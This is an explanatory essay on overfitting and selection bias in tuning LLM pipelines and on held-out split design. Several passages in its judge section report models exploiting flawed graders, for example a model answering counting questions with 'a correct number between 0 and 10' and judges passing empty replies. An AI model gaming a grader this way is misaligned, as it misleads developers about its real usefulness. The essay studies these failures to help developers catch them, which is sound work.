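The company might score every checkpoint on the development questions and keep the best. Early stopping does much the same during training. The software ends the run once the score hasn't improved for a set number of checks, then returns the best checkpoint. Both methods choose the highest-scoring candidate, as a prompt search does, so the winning score tends to be too high.

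The effect is smaller than with prompts because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. Suppose fine-tuning has stopped helping, and the company saves one checkpoint at that point and ten more over the rest of the run. All 11 are truly 70% accurate. Each gives a different result from the one before it on 1% of the development questions, and these changes are equally likely to help or hurt. The score then moves like a random walk, and the best checkpoint's score is too high by an average of:

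σ/√(2π) · (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√m)

m is the number of later checkpoints, and σ is the standard deviation of the change from one checkpoint to the next. With m = 10 and σ = √(0.01/200), or 0.7 points, the formula gives 1.4 points. The corresponding figure for 11 models with unrelated errors would be 5.1 points.

Saving 100 later checkpoints instead of ten over the same stretch of training would raise the figure only to 1.7 points, which is less than the 1.8 points added by choosing between two models with unrelated errors. The number of checkpoints matters less than how much their answers differ. Checkpoints from several training runs with different settings would usually differ more, so the chosen checkpoint's score would owe more to luck.

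Similarity does not protect against an error that all the checkpoints share. If the 200 questions happen to be easy, every checkpoint scores too high, but the company can still pick the right one. Its plan to train on traces from the development questions causes a worse problem. The model may memorise more of those answers as training continues, so the development score can keep rising after accuracy on new questions has started to fall. Early stopping relies on the development score to detect that fall, so it would probably let training continue, and the company would tend to choose a checkpoint that had memorised many of the answers.

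### When choosing becomes overfitting

Choosing settings can overfit just as training can. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed this in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, using 1,000 simulated data sets of 64 examples each. A program adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to improve its cross-validation score, which comes from repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. On average, the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, while the cross-validation score kept improving.

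Cawley and Talbot attribute this to the variance of the selection score, or how much it would change with a different sample of examples. A score that is five points too high for every candidate still ranks them correctly, but a score that is right on average may rank them wrongly if it varies a lot from sample to sample.

They found the same problem on real data. They compared two versions of a classifier on 13 benchmarks, choosing the settings of each by cross-validation. The flexible version had a separate setting for every input variable and could reproduce the simple version exactly, so with perfect selection it would never have done worse. But the simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the benchmarks. On the heart benchmark, the flexible version had the better cross-validation score but a test error of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple one.

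Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often a search throws away a better candidate in this way. They define overtuning as the difference in true performance between the current winner and the best of all the winners so far. Suppose three prompts take the lead in turn during the company's search:

| Prompt | Development score | True accuracy |
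|---|---|---|
| First leader | 72% | 70% |
| Second leader | 74% | 73% |
| Final winner | 76% | 71% |

The winner's score is five points higher than its true accuracy, but the overtuning is two points, because the company replaced a prompt with 73% accuracy with one with 71%. The search could have gained three points over the first leader, so overtuning lost two-thirds of the possible gain. If all three prompts had been 70% accurate, the winner's score would have been six points too high with no overtuning.

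Schneider and colleagues reanalysed tuning runs from seven earlier studies. Among runs in which tuning improved test performance by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 60% had no overtuning and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first configuration tried. The excluded runs, roughly 38.5% of the total, include those in which no configuration chosen later beat the first, so the 10% figure leaves out some runs in which tuning only did harm.

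Most of these runs tuned conventional models on tabular data, so the percentages may not apply to prompts or checkpoints. The factors that influenced overtuning are more likely to apply. In a closer analysis of 14,400 runs, having 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times, instead of using a single held-out split, reduced the odds by nearly 40%. Longer searches raised them, though the effect levelled off. Repeated cross-validation would be expensive for the company because it would have to fine-tune the model again for every repeat.

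### What BetterTogether does by default

DSPy's BetterTogether tool combines selection within each stage with selection between stages. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. If the developer supplies no validation set, the tool holds out 10% of the training examples to serve as one. It scores the original program on them.
2. It shuffles the remaining training examples and runs a prompt search. The default search builds 16 candidate programs with different demos, scores each on a validation set and returns the best.
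3. It scores that program on the held-out 10%.
4. It shuffles the same training examples again, fine-tunes the model on traces that pass the metric, and scores the result.
5. It shuffles them once more, runs a second prompt search and scores the result.
6. It returns whichever of the four programs scored highest, with ties going to the earlier one.

The prompt searches appear to use the same validation set as the comparison in step 6. The published source code passes a single validation set to the routine that runs all the steps. According to the documentation, a validation set specified for one step overrides the tool's default, which implies that steps without their own set use the shared one.

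If the appliance company supplied only its 600 training questions, it would have 540 for training and 60 for validation. The two searches and the comparison of four programs would produce 36 scores on those 60 questions. If 16 equally good candidates each disagreed with the original on 20% of questions, the best would score about ten points above the original by luck alone. Supplying the 200 development questions as the validation set would reduce this gap to about 5.6 points.

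Including the original program in step 6 is sensible because the tool can return it if tuning fails. But the original gets only one score, while each prompt search submits the best of 16, so the original could easily lose to a program that is no better.

Unlike the company's plan, the default keeps the validation questions out of the fine-tuning data. But shuffling the 540 training questions between steps only changes their order, which, according to DSPy, helps prevent overfitting to that order. Every question remains available to every step, so the second prompt search can take demos from questions the model has just trained on. A trace that passes may contain a remembered answer rather than reasoning that would help with a new question. In BetterTogether's original experiment, reshuffling even meant that questions used for fine-tuning could be used to score prompts in the next step.

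Schneider and colleagues tested a different kind of reshuffling, in which each configuration gets a new division into training and validation data. This prevents one lucky division from favouring the same kind of configuration throughout the search. Across all their settings, it slightly raised the odds of overtuning, but it lowered them by about 23% with a single held-out split and ROC AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks examples. BetterTogether's shuffling leaves the validation set unchanged, so it can't have this effect.

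A developer can give any step its own training and validation examples through an optional argument, but the comparison in step 6 would still use the main validation set.

### Following one lucky choice

Suppose the company keeps its development questions out of the fine-tuning file, and its first prompt search picks a prompt that scores 76% on them. The prompt's true accuracy is 70%, the same as the starting prompt's. Four of the six extra points come from wording that happens to suit these 200 questions. The other two come from answers that were right by chance on that run.

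The prompt then produces about 420 usable traces from the 600 training questions, and the company fine-tunes the model on them. The tuned model picks up the prompt's habits but becomes no more accurate. It would get 70% on new questions and about 74% on the 200 development questions, which the habits still suit. The development score no longer includes the two points from the lucky run.

In the second prompt search, the company tries a new prompt that is truly three points better and has no special fit to the development set. Whether the new prompt wins depends on how the company scores the incumbent, which is the version it would replace:

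| Source of the incumbent's score | Incumbent | New prompt | Higher on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier record | 76% | 73% | Incumbent |
| A new run on the same 200 questions | 74% | 73% | Incumbent |
| A run on 200 new questions | 70% | 73% | New prompt |

Rerunning the incumbent removes the luck of the earlier run, provided the software doesn't reuse its stored answers, but not the incumbent's fit to the questions. Rewrites that keep its wording may share that fit, so a rewrite that is no better than the incumbent can outscore a prompt that is actually better. Testing on new questions corrects for this, but results from 200 questions are still noisy. If the two prompts disagreed on 20% of them, the worse one would come out ahead about one time in six.

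An old score can also be too low. If fine-tuning improves the model, most prompts will score higher with the new weights. A company that compared a new prompt's score with the old prompt's score from before fine-tuning would give the new prompt credit for the improved weights. It needs to run both prompts with the same weights.

Rejecting the lucky prompt later doesn't undo its effect on the model. The company would have to return to an earlier checkpoint or retrain on different traces.

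Kim and colleagues describe a similar sequence in one of their WHALE runs on mathematics problems. Each cycle had only two rounds of search, and the search accepted what they call a "chance-inflated candidate". The model then adapted to that candidate, the run became unstable, and they stopped it. They recommend longer searches so that each phase gathers more evidence. But the search scores each proposal only once per question, so a longer search doesn't measure any one proposal more accurately. It can still help by finding proposals good enough to beat the lucky one.

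### Three ways of alternating

Newer methods repeat the stages in short cycles. WHALE searches over the model's prompt and the code around the model. *VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) revises the instructions and skills that guide an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. Fast-Slow Training, from *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), alternates GEPA with reinforcement learning.

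| Method | One cycle | What it keeps | Examples used to choose | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHALE | 0.6 of a pass through the training data, then six search rounds with three proposals each | The version with the highest score | The same 256 every cycle | 48.3% on question answering, against 38.3% for weights or search alone |
| VACE | Reinforcement learning, then one proposed revision | The revision, if it beats the current version | The same 53 or 58 every cycle | 45.3% on OfficeQA, against 38.8% for weights alone |
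| Fast-Slow Training | GEPA on the next six training batches, then six weight updates on those batches | Four or eight prompts that suit different problems | The upcoming training batches | An estimated ceiling of 25.0% on HoVer-hard, against 17.3% for weights alone |

WHALE and VACE both rescore the incumbent after the weights change, which avoids relying on an outdated score. They use the same examples each time, so any fit to those examples remains. In WHALE, the model that proposes changes can also read the logs from the 256 scoring examples, so the content of those examples can influence its proposals.

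The reported WHALE results are also optimistic because Kim and colleagues mark each run at its highest test accuracy and use these best points in their results tables. This favours runs whose test accuracy fluctuates more or is measured more often. This selection is unlikely to explain a ten-point lead on 700 questions, especially since they chose the competing methods' best points in the same way. Smaller differences are less certain. The mathematics test has only 60 problems, so the 1.9-point difference between the adaptive schedule and the best fixed one amounts to about one problem.

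VACE chooses its final version by validation score and keeps the test set out of the search. On OfficeQA, which asks questions about documents, the validation score rose from 30.3% for the untuned agent to 60.4% for the chosen version, while the test score rose from 32.1% to 45.3%. This is an optimism gap of about 17 points, meaning that the gain was that much larger on validation than on test. The 60.4% peak was probably lucky, because the validation score had fallen to 47.2% by the end of the same run. On AutomationBench, a set of office tasks, the optimism gap was only about three points.

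VACE's acceptance rule is also a weak filter. It accepted 25 of 44 revisions; of the rest, 17 lowered the score and two tied. With so few tasks, a revision that made no real difference would pass nearly half the time. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they reuse the validation set and that its scores are noisy. Their full method still beat a version without the rule by 4.6 points on OfficeQA and 7.0 on AutomationBench. The OfficeQA difference amounts to about five of the 109 test questions, and each figure comes from a single trained agent, so the rule's benefit is plausible but uncertain.

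Fast-Slow Training depends less on a single prompt that scored well by chance, because it keeps several prompts and scores them each cycle on the upcoming training problems instead of a fixed set. The weights then train on the same problems that GEPA used, but Tiwari and colleagues measure progress on separate validation problems. Their main accuracy curves, for both Fast-Slow Training and ordinary reinforcement learning, plot the best validation score so far, so one score that is high by chance can raise a curve for the rest of the run.

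Published comparisons between these methods are hard to interpret because they tested modified versions, so they don't rank the original methods. Kim and colleagues tested their own version of Fast-Slow Training, with a different search method and a different way of updating the weights. Qi and colleagues tested a simplified version of WHALE.

### Adaptation or overfitting

A prompt and a set of weights can adapt to each other, so that each works better with the other than with an earlier version. This is a real improvement if it also helps on new questions. Tiwari and colleagues tested for it by combining original and trained weights with original and evolved prompts. On HoVer-hard, where a model checks claims against several documents, the trained weights alone reached 11.6%, the evolved prompt alone 10.6%, and the two together 21.2%. On mathematics, almost all of the gain came from the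 weights.

In another example, WHALE's mathematics experiment, fine-tuning made the model responsive to prompt and code changes that previously had little effect. At the start, the model ran out of space before finishing 96% of its answers. Searching for better prompts and code without fine-tuning raised the share of answers with a final result in the required format from zero to only 0.6%. After a short round of fine-tuning, a search with a tenth as many attempts raised it from 0.8% to 4.4%.

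A model can also adapt too closely to the code it is fine-tuned with, even without overfitting the data. Kim and colleagues compared WHALE, which alternates fine-tuning and search, with a schedule that did all the fine-tuning first and then all the searching. On question answering, that schedule reached 43.0%, about five points below WHALE. They think the model had become too specialised to the original code and so worked less well with the code that replaced it. A larger development set would not prevent this, but shorter phases might. In mathematics, the long search seemed to overfit its 256 problems, because its score on them kept rising while test accuracy ended only 0.2 points above fine-tuning alone.

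The appliance company could run the same kind of comparison as Tiwari and colleagues, scoring the old and new prompts with both the old and new weights on questions that no stage had used. If the new pair beat both mixed pairs on those questions, the prompt and weights would suit each other. If it did so only on the 200 development questions, the likely explanation would be overfitting. The comparison would not reveal a shared quirk such as writing "min".

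## Why a held-out split from the same source can share the same quirks

An untouched test set can reveal overfitting to the development set, but it usually won't reveal quirks the two sets share because the same staff wrote both and the same program grades them.

### Two gaps in one score

Suppose the appliance company notices that its grader rejects "25 minutes" when the reference answer is "25 min", and loosens the rule to pass any reply that contains the reference answer. For simplicity, assume that the plain prompt still scores 70% and that customers would find all of its passing answers useful.

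The prompt search then tries an instruction to list every plausible answer. For the descaling question, the system replies "20 min, 25 min or 30 min", which the scorer marks correct. The plain prompt fails 60 of the 200 development questions. If the right answer is the model's second or third guess on 22 of them, listing three guesses adds 11 percentage points. The test score should rise by about the same amount, because the model is unsure about as often on the test questions. But a customer given three descaling times still has to check the manual.

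The difference between a development score and what the developer wants is the sum of two gaps:

development score − value wanted = (development score − average metric over the source) + (average metric over the source − value wanted)

The average metric over the source is the score the system would get on unlimited questions that the same staff wrote from the same manuals. The development score can exceed this average because of lucky selection, memorised answers or chance quirks in the 200 questions, and this excess is the overfitting gap. The rest of the gap is the metric gap, which remains however many questions the staff write.

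| Measure | Plain prompt | Prompt that lists answers | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development score | 70% | 81% | 11 |
| Average metric over the source | 70% | 80% | 10 |
| Share of customers who get a useful answer | 70% | 70% at best | 0 |

Here the overfitting gap is one point and the metric gap is 10. A fresh random split estimates the middle row, so subtracting the test score from the development score gives only the overfitting gap. The metric gap is in both scores and cancels out. The company would see a gap of one point and probably feel reassured. Writing 20,000 more test questions would only make the estimate of the grader's 80% pass rate more precise.

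In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi calls the metric gap the "proxy gap" and notes that a constant error doesn't change which output scores best. If the grader were five points too generous to every prompt, the company would still pick the right one. The harm comes from quirks that raise some candidates' scores more than others'. The useful number is therefore how much the metric gap grows between the starting prompt and the tuned one, which is 10 points in this example.

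Matching gains on training and held-out cases can be weaker evidence than they seem. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a prompt search on contract-editing tasks that raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi takes the close match as evidence that the improvement generalised. The match is some evidence against a large overfitting gap, although the held-out gain amounts to only two cases. It isn't evidence about the metric gap, because a language-model judge graded both groups.

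### Habits in the labels

An early example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). In 2018, researchers trained classifiers that saw only the hypothesis. The classifiers did much better than guessing the most common label, even though the label depends on the premise too, because annotators had worded true and false hypotheses in recognisably different ways. The test sets came from the same annotation process, so holding them out did not expose the problem.

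A more recent case involves plain labelling errors in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and résumés. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) checked every page against written definitions of the categories and found that about 10.5% were mislabelled. The rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

The best published model agrees with 98.8% of the test labels. If those labels are wrong as often as the rest, the model must give the same wrong label on at least 9.3% of the test pages, which is nearly nine-tenths of the labelling errors. It could not match that many random errors, so the errors must follow patterns that the model learned from the training pages. A model that classified every page correctly would score only 89.5%.

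The appliance company staff's habit of writing "min" is a milder version of the same problem.

### Question templates

Programs often generate benchmark questions from templates, and the answers can follow patterns too. VSI-Bench contains questions about the layout of rooms shown in videos, and the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". CV-Bench, which uses still images, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 that mention them.

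Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much a model could gain from such patterns without seeing any images. They divided each benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a text-only language model on the questions and answers in four parts, and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been held out. Training raised the score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench.

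They also fine-tuned a model that takes video input. Its 10,000 training questions used VSI-Bench's templates but came from other rooms, so the benchmark's own questions were held out in the usual sense. The model's score rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the video and from 25.9% to 44.7% without it. The gain was almost as large without the video, which suggests that much of the improvement did not come from better spatial reasoning.

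A model can do well without the image for reasons other than a template quirk. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with pictures, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures. But training the text-only model on the other parts of MMMU did not help it, so GPT-4o was probably relying on general knowledge. The training step distinguishes a pattern in the benchmark from something the model already knew.

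### Copies and common sources

Random splits also fail when the collection contains several versions of the same item. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of RVL-CDIP's test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The share was almost the same for the validation pages, which suggests that the copies were in the collection before the split.

All the pages, even those with no copies, come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and 92% carry an identification code from the litigation. A classifier that used only features of these codes put 69% of pages in the right category, compared with about 6% for random guessing. A leading model lost 11 points when Larson and Leach removed the codes.

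Developers can create copies themselves. *SHELF* (2026) describes a pilot collection in which eight language models each wrote documents from the same 600 briefs, and reports that a random split put versions of 598 briefs on both sides. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) reports that half of the random test set in a collection of posts about mental health was linked to other records, because someone had added altered copies of existing posts. The appliance company would have this problem if it asked a model to reword its 1,000 questions and then shuffled the originals and rewordings together before splitting them.

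Removing duplicates first helps, but some get through. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) removed near-duplicates from its collection of old Polish texts and then checked the held-out documents again. In 51 of 2,944 documents, at least 90% of the five-word sequences also occurred in the training text. The causes included the same newspaper issues under neighbouring library numbers and the same book scanned by two libraries.

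A test set that repeats text from the training set can still be a fair test. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, studied programs that assign product codes to lines in purchase records from two American states. Government offices buy the same things repeatedly, so about 60% of the lines in a random test set repeated text from the training set. On California's records, a simple classifier got 56.0% of the repeated lines right and 31.9% of the new ones. Its overall accuracy of 45.9% would be a fair forecast for an office whose future purchases repeat just as often.

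The overall figure would be a bad forecast for Gupta's own product, which looks up repeated items first and sends only the rest to a model. Over one month, human reviewers at three customer organisations accepted 32.4% of the model's 1,084 suggestions, which is close to the estimate for new text and far below the overall figure. The match with the new-text estimate may be partly luck, since the customers used different product categories from the benchmark and their acceptance rates differed by about nine points. But the example illustrates that the right test depends on which cases will reach the model in use.

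### Where the model writes the answer

A grader usually has to find the answer in a longer reply before checking it. If tuning teaches a model to put its answer where the grader looks, the score rises even when the answers stay the same.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this for models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. These models tend to put their final answers in a box, using a typesetting command common in mathematics. On one multiple-choice science question, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model ended with a boxed B. Both were right, but a grader that accepts only boxed answers gave credit only to the trained model. Over 500 such questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points with that grader and 9.8 points when the same replies were scored by a grader that accepts either form.

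When Lyu used the more flexible grader, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 across four pairs of original and trained models, with about seven billion parameters per model, and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. This means 82% of the reported gain came from the format. Lyu chose which graders to apply to these benchmarks, so the figure does not measure how inflated published results are. The share also varies between models, and almost none of the gain came from the format for a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training method.

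These benchmarks had different authors and subjects from the training problems. The new questions did not help because the rule for finding answers had stayed the same.

Prompt searches can also affect the format. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, another prompt optimiser, on HotpotQA. The starting prompt told the model to return a single JSON object, a format that other software can read, "and nothing else". The metric compared the answer in the reply's first JSON object with the reference, so any text before the object did not affect the score.

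With a generous limit on reply length, the optimised prompts raised exact-match accuracy on held-out questions from 19.3% to between 54.9% and 63.9%. They also led the model to write its reasoning before the JSON object in 26% to 62% of replies, compared with 2.7% for the starting prompt. Software that expected only JSON would reject those replies. When Han and Kim limited replies to 200 tokens, 14% to 47% ended before any answer appeared.

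The accuracy gain is real here, and replies from the starting prompt also broke the format rule, mostly by adding formatting marks that software can easily strip. But the metric left out something the prompt explicitly required. Whether that matters depends on the software that reads the replies, and testing on more HotpotQA questions would not show whether it does.

### Weaknesses of a model used as judge

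A language model can judge long or varied answers that a string comparison can't handle, but its mistakes often follow a pattern. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that compare a reply with a reference answer. Some judges accepted replies with no content, such as "Thought process:" or a single colon, up to 80% of the time. This happened across five benchmarks because the weakness was in the judges, not in particular questions.

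A model can learn to exploit such weaknesses during training without anyone pointing them out. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes an early experiment in which a model trained against a poorly designed judge for more than 500 steps began answering counting questions with "a correct number between 0 and 10", much like the reply that lists three descaling times. Trace filtering would then make such replies more common in the company's fine-tuning data.

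A stronger judge reduces the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained against a weak judge exploited its mistakes about seven times as much as one trained against a strong judge. But the two judges made similar kinds of mistake in similar proportions, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a requirement or was merely on the right topic. A developer who checks one judge with another may therefore miss an exploit that works on both.

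Some of a judge's mistakes come from its preferences more than from details it misses. Wahi describes a program that repeatedly requested memory and never released it, which would eventually make it crash. The judge gave the program four out of five for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it one. A judge with fixed preferences would also reward the same words on any new case in the earlier example, where a prompt adopted its judge's favourite vocabulary.

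### What to hold out

The metric gap can come from the questions, the grader or both. Changing the questions can expose habits of the people who wrote them, while changing the grader can expose replies that pass without being useful. The appliance company could make any of these checks:

| Check | What the company would do | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by document | Keep all questions about one manual on the same side | Facts and wording learned from particular manuals | The abbreviation "min", which every manual uses |
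| Split by template | Hold out one form of question, such as "How long does … take?" | Answer patterns tied to that form | Habits common to all forms |
| Split by time | Tune on older manuals and test on newer ones | Facts and habits that have since changed | Habits that have stayed the same |
| Separate collection | Use real customers' questions, with answers from different staff | The question writers' habits | Lists of guesses, if the grader still passes them |
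| Second grader | Ask someone to judge whether stored replies are useful | Lists of guesses, and credit for writing "min" | Gaps between the staff's questions and customers' questions |

These checks work only if the company keeps them out of tuning, as it would its ordinary test set.

### Splits by topic or document

A group-disjoint split puts every example from the same topic, document or other group on the same side. The difficulty is deciding what makes two examples related. Once the developer has decided, they link all related examples and assign each linked group as a whole.

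*Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tests an agent that converts Oracle database code to PostgreSQL. In the original split, 72% of the 367 test cases shared their correct answer with an example elsewhere in the data. Grouping examples by correct answer reduced this to zero, but most of the test cases' documentation families still appeared in training. Grouping by both answer and documentation was impossible because it put 96% of all examples in one group.

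Even an imperfect grouping can change which system looks best. On Washington State's purchase records, Gupta compared a small fine-tuned language model with a program that copied the code of the most similar earlier purchase. With a random split, the copying program scored 87.5% and the language model 87.1%. When Gupta kept all lines with the same text on the same side of the split, the copying program fell to 79.5% and the language model to 83.0%.

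Grouping related questions in the same split does not remove quirks that the groups share. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about one room together, the held-out questions covered new rooms but used the same templates. Their text-only language model still gained 17.0 points on VSI-Bench, compared with 17.9 without the grouping.

### A prompt search tested on new topics

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, October 2026) tested GEPA with a topic-disjoint split. The agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. Questions based on the same article stayed in the same split. GEPA read traces from 24 training tasks and scored candidate prompts on 24 validation tasks. The test set had 500 tasks on 254 topics that appeared in neither the training nor the validation set.

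The reward runs from 0 to 1. A wrong answer gets 0, and a right answer gets a weighted average of four scores, which measure whether the cited links exist in the collection, the pages are relevant, the pages support the claims, and the citations are properly numbered. Language models judge relevance and support.

In the first run, the average reward on the test set rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107. Two more runs with different random seeds gained 0.130 and 0.112. These gains are good evidence that the prompts helped on new topics. The validation gain in the first run was much larger, at 0.202. Across the three runs, the validation gain exceeded the test gain by 0.034 to 0.160.

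Memorisation probably doesn't explain the difference, even though nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of answers to training questions. Lumer and colleagues tested this by scoring the prompt on the 24 training questions. It gained only 0.090, so the list seems to have done little even where it should have helped most. A stronger argument is that the validation tasks shared no topics with the training tasks, so answers to the training questions could hardly have raised the validation score.

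Lumer and colleagues blame lucky selection instead, and their figures are consistent with that. The change in reward varied across test tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.32, which implies a standard error of about 0.065 on 24 tasks. The first run produced six rewrites. If all six had been equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would have looked about 0.08 better than it was. The average difference between validation and test gains over the three runs was 0.106.

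Sharing topics made little difference in this study. The prompt gained 0.112 on 96 new questions about the training topics, which is not clearly more than the 0.079 it gained on unseen topics. The useful parts of the prompt were probably its general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation. A version without the memorised answers gained 0.047 on 100 test tasks, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant.

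The reward was the same in every split, so the study tests whether the gain carries over to new topics, not whether the reward measures good research. One of the prompt's rules was to cite only pages from the collection. The link score gives credit for doing so, and the rule raised it from 0.827 to 0.913 on a sample of test tasks. The rule may make sense for an agent that always uses this collection, but it would be little help to one that searches the open web. Lumer and colleagues acknowledge that their findings about links apply only to this collection.

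The researchers also made two small checks of the judges. A judge from another company found a gain of 0.129 on 12 tasks, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same tasks. With so few tasks, the standard error is roughly 0.09, so neither figure is clearly different from zero. One of the researchers also labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judges' decisions. The original judge agreed with the researcher on 80% of decisions about whether a page supported a claim, and it was too lenient in seven of its nine mistakes. These overall rates don't show whether the judge was more lenient towards reports from the optimised prompt, which would inflate the gain.

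Lumer and colleagues expect more trouble in narrow fields where the same names, facts and document layouts recur. The appliance company's manuals fit this description well. For such fields, Lumer and colleagues suggest splitting by named entity or document source.

### Splits by template

To split by template, a developer has to decide when two questions have the same form. For database questions, *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) replaces the names and values in each correct query with placeholders. Queries whose structure then matches have the same template and go on the same side of the split, even if they request different columns from different tables.

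Splitting by template prevents a model from scoring well by recalling a familiar structure and filling in new names. But the unfamiliar templates may also be harder. In *FRASE* (2025), models that turn questions into database queries did much worse on templates they had not seen in training. The correct queries in that test set were also much longer than those in the training set, so length may explain some of the drop.

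### Splits by time

A time-based split uses older examples for tuning and newer ones for testing. It is often the most realistic test, because a deployed system handles inputs that arrive after it was tuned. But the newer examples can repeat older ones. When Gupta tested on later purchases, about half of California's test lines and a quarter of Washington's repeated earlier text. Gupta left them in because offices do buy the same items again.

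Researchers also check whether a model memorised a benchmark by comparing its scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff. The result depends on how the questions were made. *Test of Time* (2025) tests this with questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Scores on fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the papers can fall after the cutoff, but scores on questions that a language model wrote from the same papers showed no such decline. A flat trend is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen the source material.

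In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), models did not do consistently worse on recent exams than on older ones, which suggests they had not just memorised the old papers. The exams could still share a quirk, since an exam board can keep the same style of question for years and the models could benefit from it on both old and new exams.

### Data from somewhere else

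A separately collected test set differs from the training data in the most ways, because different people gather different examples for their own reasons. Larson and Leach took models trained on RVL-CDIP and tested them on documents of the same types from other sources. Models that used only the image lost 14 to 28 points, while models that used the text lost 3 to 4. A random split of the original pages would not have shown how much more the image-only models depended on how documents in that archive looked.

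Data from an independent source can be scarce. Larson and Leach found that 29 of 34 papers reporting document-classification results on RVL-CDIP used only data from the same tobacco archive. Some of these papers added a second benchmark, but it also came from that archive. A developer should therefore check where a benchmark's examples came from before treating it as independent.

The appliance company is in a better position because its customers will ask new questions anyway. It would need to write reference answers for them, ideally with staff who did not work on the first 1,000. Those staff would have to write the answers without seeing the old conventions, or "min" might appear in the new answers too.

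### A grader that no stage optimised

Changing the grader usually takes less work than changing the questions, because the company can reuse stored replies. Lyu's comparison regraded existing replies and needed no new training. To check the flexible grader, Lyu had language models read samples of the replies, with the source model and the right answer hidden. This check attributed 77% of the gain to format, close to the program's 82%. The agreement is more convincing because the two methods shared no code.

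For some tasks, a developer can build an exact grader and use it only to monitor training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training runs in which a deliberately flawed grader supplied the model's rewards while an exact one scored every output in the background, showing the gap between the two scores at each step. Training on one of the flawed graders produced a lower true reward than training on the exact one in every repeated run, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them.

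Most developers have no exact grader and use a second judge model or a person. A second judge needs its own test data if anyone tunes it. Wahi adjusted one judge until it matched human scores exactly on 80% of 15 code folders, but it matched the reference scores on only 51.9% of all 54 folders in the benchmark. The reference scores for the other 39 folders came from a model calibrated on the human scores, so the 51.9% only partly measures agreement with people.

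A person can concentrate on replies whose grade changed. If the listing prompt changes about 20 of the company's 200 test replies from fail to pass, an employee could read those 20 in a few minutes and see that they are lists of guesses. The employee should also sample replies that passed both times, because some of them may also have changed from clear answers to lists without affecting the score.

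### When a lower score means harder questions

A system that does worse on a new kind of data may have relied on a quirk, or the new data may be harder. The effect of difficulty can be large. Average scores on Recht and colleagues' ImageNet test sets differed by about 14 points depending on how they selected the photographs.

Changing the split can also make the test set easier. In Gupta's random split of the California records, the fine-tuned language model correctly classified 29.6% of the test lines whose text was not in the training data. When the split kept identical lines together, all the test lines had new text, and the model got 40.4% right. This is probably because a random split puts most common items in both the training and test sets, so the test lines with new text are mainly rare purchases. Grouping identical lines means that common items in the test set are new as well, and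 these are easier to classify.

The appliance company can allow for difficulty by testing the plain prompt on the same new questions. Suppose the tuned system falls from 80% on the staff's questions to 62% on customers' questions, and the plain prompt falls from 70% to 60%. The customers' questions are harder for both, so the tuned system's 18-point drop makes the problem look worse than it is. Its lead over the plain prompt, which shrinks from 10 points to two, is more informative. Even this doesn't prove that the lost eight points came from a quirk. The tuned system could have a real advantage on questions about cleaning, for example, which customers might rarely ask.

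The clearest tests keep the questions the same and change only the suspected quirk. Larson and Leach removed the codes from the same pages, and Brown and colleagues switched off the video for the same questions. The company could rescore its stored replies with a rule that fails any reply giving more than one answer. If the listing prompt's 10-point gain then disappears, harder questions can't be the explanation. But someone can only write such a rule for a quirk they already suspect, so the company would still need customers' questions and a human reader to find the others.

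## Giving each stage its own data

Customers' questions and a human reader can expose quirks in the development questions or the grader. Overfitting has a simpler remedy, which is to score each stage on questions no earlier stage has used. But the appliance company has only 200 development questions to divide among the stages.

### Why new questions remove old luck

Suppose the company finishes its first prompt search and its fine-tuning, then scores the tuned system on questions that neither stage used. The prompt and weights are already fixed, so although they may suit the old questions partly by luck, they cannot have been fitted to the new ones. The score will still vary by chance, but on average it will equal the system's true accuracy.

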